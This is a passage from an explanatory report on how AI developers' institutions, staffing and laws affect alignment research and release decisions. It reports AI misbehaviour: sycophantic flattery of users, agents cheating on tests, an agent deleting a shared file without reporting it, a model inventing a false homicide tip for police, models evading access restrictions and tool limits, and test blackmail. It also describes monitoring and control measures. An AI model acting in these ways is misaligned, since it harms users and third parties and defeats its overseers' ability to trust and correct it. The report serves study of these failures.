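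In a bigger change in July, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, announced he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

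Chen said the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen also pointed out that OpenAI was training models much faster and had cut the time between releases. The faster pace is a good reason to involve safety staff earlier, but it also gives them less time for each model, which is a problem for any experiment that takes longer than a release cycle.

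Then, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

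The two accounts agree that senior staff in separate subject areas do the assessments, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The previous head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying AI that improves itself after about five months in the role. He was at least the third person to lead Preparedness since late 2023.

Some of the year's departures may have had nothing to do with safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions that several safety leaders left, along with the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. One of its sources thought the departing executives were underperformers who should have been removed sooner. Even so, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from early 2024 to late 2026 could have had several managers and worked in two or three teams that no longer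 exist.

### A separate team or safety staff everywhere?

Alignment researchers benefit from working close to the people who train the models, because they often want to change what training rewards and can't do that once training is over. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* acknowledges this case for moving safety work closer to model development. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them. OpenAI's extra alignment training in August would have been hard for a team with no say in how training was run.

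A separate safety team has its own budget and its own boss. When one manager is responsible for both releasing a model and keeping it safe, that manager can trade one against the other without anyone else knowing. With a separate safety team, the two sides have to argue about that tradeoff, and other people can hear the argument.

A single team can also see how risks combine. Suppose one group finds that a model is slightly below the danger threshold for hacking, and another finds that it is slightly below the threshold for self-improvement. Both findings are correct, but a model that can improve itself a little may soon become better at hacking, and neither group is responsible for checking whether it will.

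Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to its generative AI division, where it said they would continue to work on preventing harm. Google DeepMind has kept a dedicated team for the safety and alignment of human-level AI within its research organisation. Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. No one has shown that any of these approaches produced more or better alignment research than the others, and the companies differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison to show it.

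The August pause at OpenAI is some evidence for integration. It came weeks after the company merged safety with research and reportedly split up Preparedness, so the merger at least didn't prevent the pause. But OpenAI paused after the hack had already embarrassed it in public, and a safety team most needs independence when it is worried about something that hasn't happened yet.

The best arrangement is probably to put the people who invent training methods inside the training teams, and to give the people who decide whether a model is safe enough their own computing budget and a boss who isn't responsible for the launch. Carlsmith calls these two kinds of work "safety progress" and "risk evaluation." OpenAI has oversight bodies outside the research division, including a Safety and Security Committee, but under the July plan even the head of safety systems reported to the vice president in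 charge of research.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff didn't grasp how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they expected every rival to be less careful.

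Coxon's resignation was widely covered as a story about AI safety, though he didn't work on a safety team. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) mentions that he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His resignation therefore took no one away from alignment research and, if anything, removed someone from capabilities research. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He therefore probably wasn't acting for money, though that doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

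Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Employees are rarely this free to speak while their company prepares to sell shares to the public. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, partly because stronger models follow their users' intentions more often.

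Anthropic's safety staff have also left with complaints. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, resigned in February. In a resignation letter quoted by 10News, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was difficult to let the company's values really guide what it did.

### OpenAI's October firings

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

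Korbak says that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told on an exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

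OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" unrelated to raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. The company didn't answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

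Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, and a company with dangerous models has to be able to punish people who mishandle secrets. But the researchers have given specific accounts, which OpenAI has not done. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes Balesni's more serious accusation, that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, though no public evidence proves it.

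The firings could harm research even if OpenAI was entirely justified. In an open letter, the three fired employees warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but not exactly which documents are off limits, will probably share less of everything, including permitted results that evaluators need.

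Work like Balesni's may be at stake. He was coordinating with other companies to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. No developer can protect monitorability alone if rivals gain by abandoning it, so someone has to talk to those rivals. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping models monitorable and placing outside safety auditors within the company. It could reduce the chilling effect considerably by publishing rules on what staff may share with outsiders.

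### Agreements not to speak

Companies can also silence people after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* follows the dispute into June.

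That month 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* gives confidentiality agreements as their main complaint. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the signers offered few details about what their companies had done wrong. The agreements may explain some of that, but they also make it hard to judge whether the warnings deserve attention.

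California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, so it gives little help to a researcher who loses their job for talking to a private evaluator such as METR.

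These protections mainly help people report a danger they already know about, and are less help with the research itself. An employee with strong whistleblower protection may still have no chips to run experiments on, and a manager can deny a project resources without retaliating against anyone.

### How much research has been lost?

Resignations from safety teams are easy to see, but their number doesn't measure how much research is lost, because that depends on what people do next. If the 14 people in Kokotajlo's count all found similar work after six months, alignment research lost seven researcher-years in total. If half of them left the field for good, it loses seven researcher-years every year.

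Superalignment is the best test case because its output is public. In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested how well a weak model could supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. GPT-4, when trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. In June 2024, after the team had ended, OpenAI published a method for breaking GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million pieces that are easier to interpret. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote that paper, so OpenAI still published work that was nearly finished when the team ended.

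The research programme also continued. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, to work on supervising stronger AI and automating alignment research. Chen and colleagues later used an Anthropic model for their automated research. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, also moved to Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2026). Kokotajlo instead turned to forecasting, and Brundage to independent policy research.

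OpenAI's troubles, then, probably delayed research in the field as a whole more than they destroyed it, but the effect on OpenAI's own models is different. On the realistic reading of "safety range", a method developed at Anthropic helps OpenAI only if Anthropic publishes it and OpenAI has people who can adapt it to its own systems. Some knowledge doesn't transfer between developers at all, such as which experiments failed on a particular unreleased model. If a developer loses its best alignment researchers to a rival and keeps building stronger models, its safety range can stop growing even while the field makes good progress.

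Counting papers wouldn't show how large the damage was. A company may publish less because it has become more secretive, because its researchers are doing less, or because they are busy protecting the next release. The last is plausible at OpenAI, since little of its monitoring work in the summer of 2026 would appear in a journal.

Departures and lost research can also occur together even if the departures cause little of the loss, because competition contributes to both. It shortens deadlines, takes chips away from long-term projects and drives worried people to resign. Coxon's complaint was about the race itself, and no improvement in his working conditions would have addressed it.

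The evidence is strongest for computing power and weakest for reorganisations. Leike, who ran Superalignment, described the shortage of computing power directly, other sources supported him, and it is easy to see how a shortage would hold back experiments. Reorganisations could plausibly help or harm research, but there is no good measure of their effect. Hubinger's admission also suggests that there is a limit to what better conditions could achieve. Anthropic employs many prominent alignment researchers and lets some of them criticise the company in public, but they still don't have a plan for superintelligence.

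## Do safety findings change what gets built and released?

When a safety researcher finds a problem with a model, the finding has to reach someone who can act on it and who thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who understand a finding best are therefore advising decision-makers who also have a product to launch.

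A finding is more likely to change what a company does if the company decided beforehand how it would respond. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development too, even if nobody plans to release it. When Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI already had a rule requiring stronger safeguards, so nobody had to argue for them from scratch.

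Those levels measure what a model can do, but alignment concerns what it tends to do, which is harder to set limits on in advance. Suppose a tester at Alder finds that a new model deceives its users in 3% of long tasks, and that fixing this would take two weeks. If the previous model deceived users in 4%, the tester can correctly report a serious fault while the product manager correctly reports an improvement. Without an agreed limit, the decision depends on whether Alder is willing to spend two weeks on the fix.

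### The alignment tax

A fix like this one adds to the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) distinguishes two broad approaches to this tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

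In a hypothetical case, Alder's researchers have a training method that makes models less deceptive. Using it would add $20 million to the computing bill, cost $60 million in sales by delaying the launch two weeks, and cost another $20 million by making the model slightly worse at its job, for a total alignment tax of $100 million.

Alder thinks there is a 4% chance that, without the method, the model will do something that costs the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The method would halve that chance, saving an expected $20 million (2% of $1 billion). The managers also care about safety for its own sake and would pay another $30 million for it. They don't use the method because it costs more than the $50 million they would pay in total.

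Suppose researchers improve the method so that it delays the launch by only one week. The tax falls to $70 million, but Alder still doesn't adopt the method. If they then remove the delay, the tax falls to $40 million and Alder adopts it. Someone who looked only at Alder's products would conclude that the first improvement was worthless, although Alder would not have adopted the method without both.

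Alder's limit can also rise. If new tests convinced the managers that the chance of an accident was 16%, halving it would save an expected $80 million. With the extra $30 million, they would be willing to pay $110 million and would use even the original method. A safety finding can therefore change a decision without making any method cheaper. Managers who want to launch also have a motive to doubt such a finding.

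If an accident would cost other people $10 billion on top of Alder's $1 billion, halving the 4% chance of one is worth $220 million in total. Any method that costs between $50 million and $220 million is then worth using, but Alder won't use it unless somebody makes the company bear more of the damage. Rivals can also affect the tax, because Alder would lose fewer sales if they accepted the same delay.

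Developers do sometimes accept a large overhead for safety, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked another company, when the danger was no longer just an estimate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of how the model got through its checks.

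OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

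The company then ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No test looked for sycophancy |
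| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A few experienced people had a bad feeling about the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI decided to launch it, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well.

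The trial was a poor way to find this fault because many people enjoy flattery. It also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new signal had just trained the model to improve, so the model would score well on them even if it had become worse in other ways. The experts' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that a model had to pass before release. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. This is good evidence for the competence view, because the company failed to use knowledge it already had.

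OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It spent the weekend watching how people used the model, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also changed its release process. Deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, and the company committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement even when user trials looked good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to describe the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones. These are real changes, but they came after millions of users had exposed the fault. Going back to an older model was also easy, so the episode doesn't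 show what OpenAI would do if a fix took months or made the model noticeably worse at coding.

A laboratory experiment can also change training before an accident happens. In earlier tests, frontier models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in fictional scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated its own models' blackmail and blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company says its newer models no longer behave this way. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a human helper. Developers evidently can train away a failure that someone has measured and published, but it is much less clear whether related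 failures disappear with it.

### Why do some models cheat so much more than others?

If developers act on safety findings to different degrees, their models should behave differently on tests written by someone else. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public comparison. One of the benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

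| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) describes one of the failures in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent that was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

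Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could plausibly be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's, but not to Grok 4.7's.

Differences between developers don't fully explain the rates either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's smaller, faster models and belongs to an older generation than Neon, so size, age and training could all contribute to that gap. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a rate 10 points lower than Opus 5's, but the newer model is probably more capable as well as better trained.

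Capability matters because an agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. In a simplified model where agents cheat only when they are stuck:

cheating rate = P(stuck) × P(cheats when stuck)

Suppose two agents both cheat half the time when they are stuck. One gets stuck on 60% of tasks and the other on 8%. The first will cheat in 30% of runs and the second in 4%, although they are equally honest. The second agent's rate would rise to 30% if its tasks were hard enough to leave it stuck 60% of the time. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks could therefore be false reassurance about a model that companies will soon use on much harder ones.

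The UK AI Security Institute has tested older models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating hardly changed across these three OpenAI releases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, "and not just raw capability". Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, so an Anthropic model did better than the OpenAI models, the reverse of Gray Swan's results. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different generations of models.

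The instructions also make a large difference. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the prompt. The cheating rate was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models at some point cheated more after a warning. What agents see their teammates do can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

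Gray Swan tested all the models on the same scenarios, so a lenient prompt can't by itself explain why one cheated 60 times as often as another. A different choice of scenarios could still change the ranking. On Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

Developers' training choices probably explain a good deal of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but nobody yet knows how much. Gray Swan could find out more by giving stronger models harder tasks, so that every model was equally likely to get stuck, and then comparing how often they cheat. If GPT-6.2 Astra still cheated in about 1% of runs, OpenAI would have good evidence that its alignment training works.

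The tracker could also discourage developers from cheating, because customers can now compare models without relying on the companies' own figures. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers, so customers must put some trust in its conflict-of-interest policy.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

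A developer can't act on a failure it hasn't noticed. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

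The model was supposed to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The police filed the false tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

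Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October along with several others. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the security incidents it reported over the summer.

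Slow detection hurts research even when the harm is small. Suppose Alder runs 1,000 such tests a day, and its model does something harmful in one of every 10,000. If detection takes 72 days, the model will fail about seven times before anyone looks at the first case. If fixing and retraining the model takes another two weeks, Alder can go from failure to fix about four times a year. If it detected failures within a day, it could do this 24 times a year. After a long delay, Alder may also have replaced the model, so the fix would apply to a system nobody uses.

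A detector built after one kind of failure may well miss the next kind. Anthropic had already built a real-time classifier after its summer incidents, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. But Haiku was supposed to be on the internet, and it filled in an ordinary form.

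Asking a model whether it tried to cheat is not a reliable way to find out. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

A developer can learn a lot from the record of a failure, but only if it finds the failure first. In September, Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its security incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. The experiment weakened the most reassuring explanation, that the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real.

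Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will reliably catch such behaviour. This protects the public and was probably the right decision, but it also means the company can no longer see how its models behave on real websites, where it found these failures.

### What outsiders can require

Companies have adopted some new checks that no law required. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation that would cover safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. Ideally each document would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

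Even an imperfect safety case shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to launch. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, testers with doubts would have had to justify stopping it. But a safety case would have revealed the update's sycophancy only if someone had thought to ask for evidence about it.

In November OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves between stages. Some of these safeguards take effect without a manager's decision. For example, the system stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

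OpenAI has also let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the first. They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment at OpenAI, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives outsiders a much better chance of finding what staff have missed. However, the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it.

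Government testers can publicise a finding, but that doesn't oblige a company to fix it. In August, the UK institute's tests revealed that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and doesn't license them.

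Three American states have gone further by passing laws that apply to the largest developers.

| Law | Starts | Main duties | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments when releasing a model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Which alignment tests to run and what counts as passing |
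| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | How much to spend on alignment and which methods to use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus an annual independent audit | How ambitious its alignment goals are |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York duties. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state.

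California's law covers alignment to some extent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and developers have to explhow they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it complies with this law and the European Union's AI Act, therefore applies to some internal uses of its models. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly because it includes practices the law doesn't require.

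The law counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The sycophantic GPT-4o and the false police tip both fall far below that threshold. Developers can learn from failures like these with the least harm, but a company may keep most of them to itself.

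None of the duties in the table requires a developer to solve a particular alignment problem or stops it from releasing a model that cheats in half its runs. A California developer that skips a strict test breaks the law only if it promised to run that test. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although a vague framework may embarrass them when customers and journalists compare it with a rival's. Companies can also weaken a promise later if they publish and explain the change.

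New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Alder would save $100 million by skipping its training method, so a fine of that size would barely affect its decision. A scandal over a public violation, or a lawsuit that used the company's own framework as evidence, might cost it far more.

The deadline for reporting an incident is counted from when the developer learns of it. A company that takes 72 days to discover a serious incident can still report it on time, and one that doesn't search its logs will have little to report. An auditor could find out whether a company is missing incidents by asking how it looks for failures and checking a sample of its logs. Of the three states, only Illinois will require an audit, and the first isn't due until 2028.

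## What do aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight show about institutions and technical safety?

Advanced AI is too new to have a long accident record, so nobody can yet count how often management made the difference between a near miss and a disaster. Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have such records, and public inquiries into their worst accidents established what the engineers knew beforehand and what their organisations did with that knowledge. These findings help to distinguish institutional incompetence from gaps in scientific knowledge.

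### Two space shuttles

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had found that hot gas damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C).

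The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. NASA officials questioned this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it while their engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the advice or the objections, and that they would probably have postponed the flight if they had known everything. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at NASA's Marshall centre, testified that he had chosen not to report the matter to his superiors, although his deputy thought he should. Senior officials had also been unaware of an earlier warning. After a seal failed in 1985, Marshall's booster manager put a hold on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Three senior officials responsible for Challenger's readiness never knew about the hold.

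The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under management's.

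The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each flight would get through 24 flights 79% of the time. NASA also treated warnings as reassurance. On one flight, gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it had failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under normal load, because the designers didn't intend it to crack. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it counts each harmless escape from a test environment as evidence that its containment works.

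NASA lost Columbia in February 2003, again with seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and hot gas entered through it when the shuttle returned to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off in at least 65 earlier missions, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

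Columbia's engineers knew less than Challenger's, though. They suspected damage but couldn't show it, and many people at NASA doubted that light foam could break the wing's hard edge until investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing edge and made a large hole. The engineers did know that they were uncertain and that photographs would help.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

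The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) found several warnings inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful and left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid anything that would require simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it.

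The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated Boeing, also failed. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. The agency had relied heavily on Boeing employees to check Boeing's work, a practice which is relevant to how governments design audits of AI developers.

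### A case where nobody knew

The Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them to guard against fire and other suspected causes, and returned them to service in March. About two weeks later a second one broke up, killing 21.

British investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flying does. The metal cracked near a corner of an opening after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, 1,221 of them real. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated small stresses eventually break a part that could withstand any one of them.

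De Havilland, the manufacturer, had tested for this, and a section of cabin had survived more than 16,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had previously used the same section in a strength test at about twice the normal pressure, which probably hardened the metal at its weakest points and made the section last longer than a real plane's cabin would. No engineer had warned managers of the danger, and the public inquiry found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

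Better management could still have prevented the second crash, because the airline and the government put the Comet back in service without knowing why the first plane had broken up. They kept it grounded after the second crash, and a redesigned version began carrying passengers in 1958. An institution that can't explain a failure can at least refuse to continue until it can. This is what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, and it was unusually practical for the Comet because investigators could safely reproduce the failure in a tank.

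### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) estimates a passenger's risk of being killed each time they board a commercial flight.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

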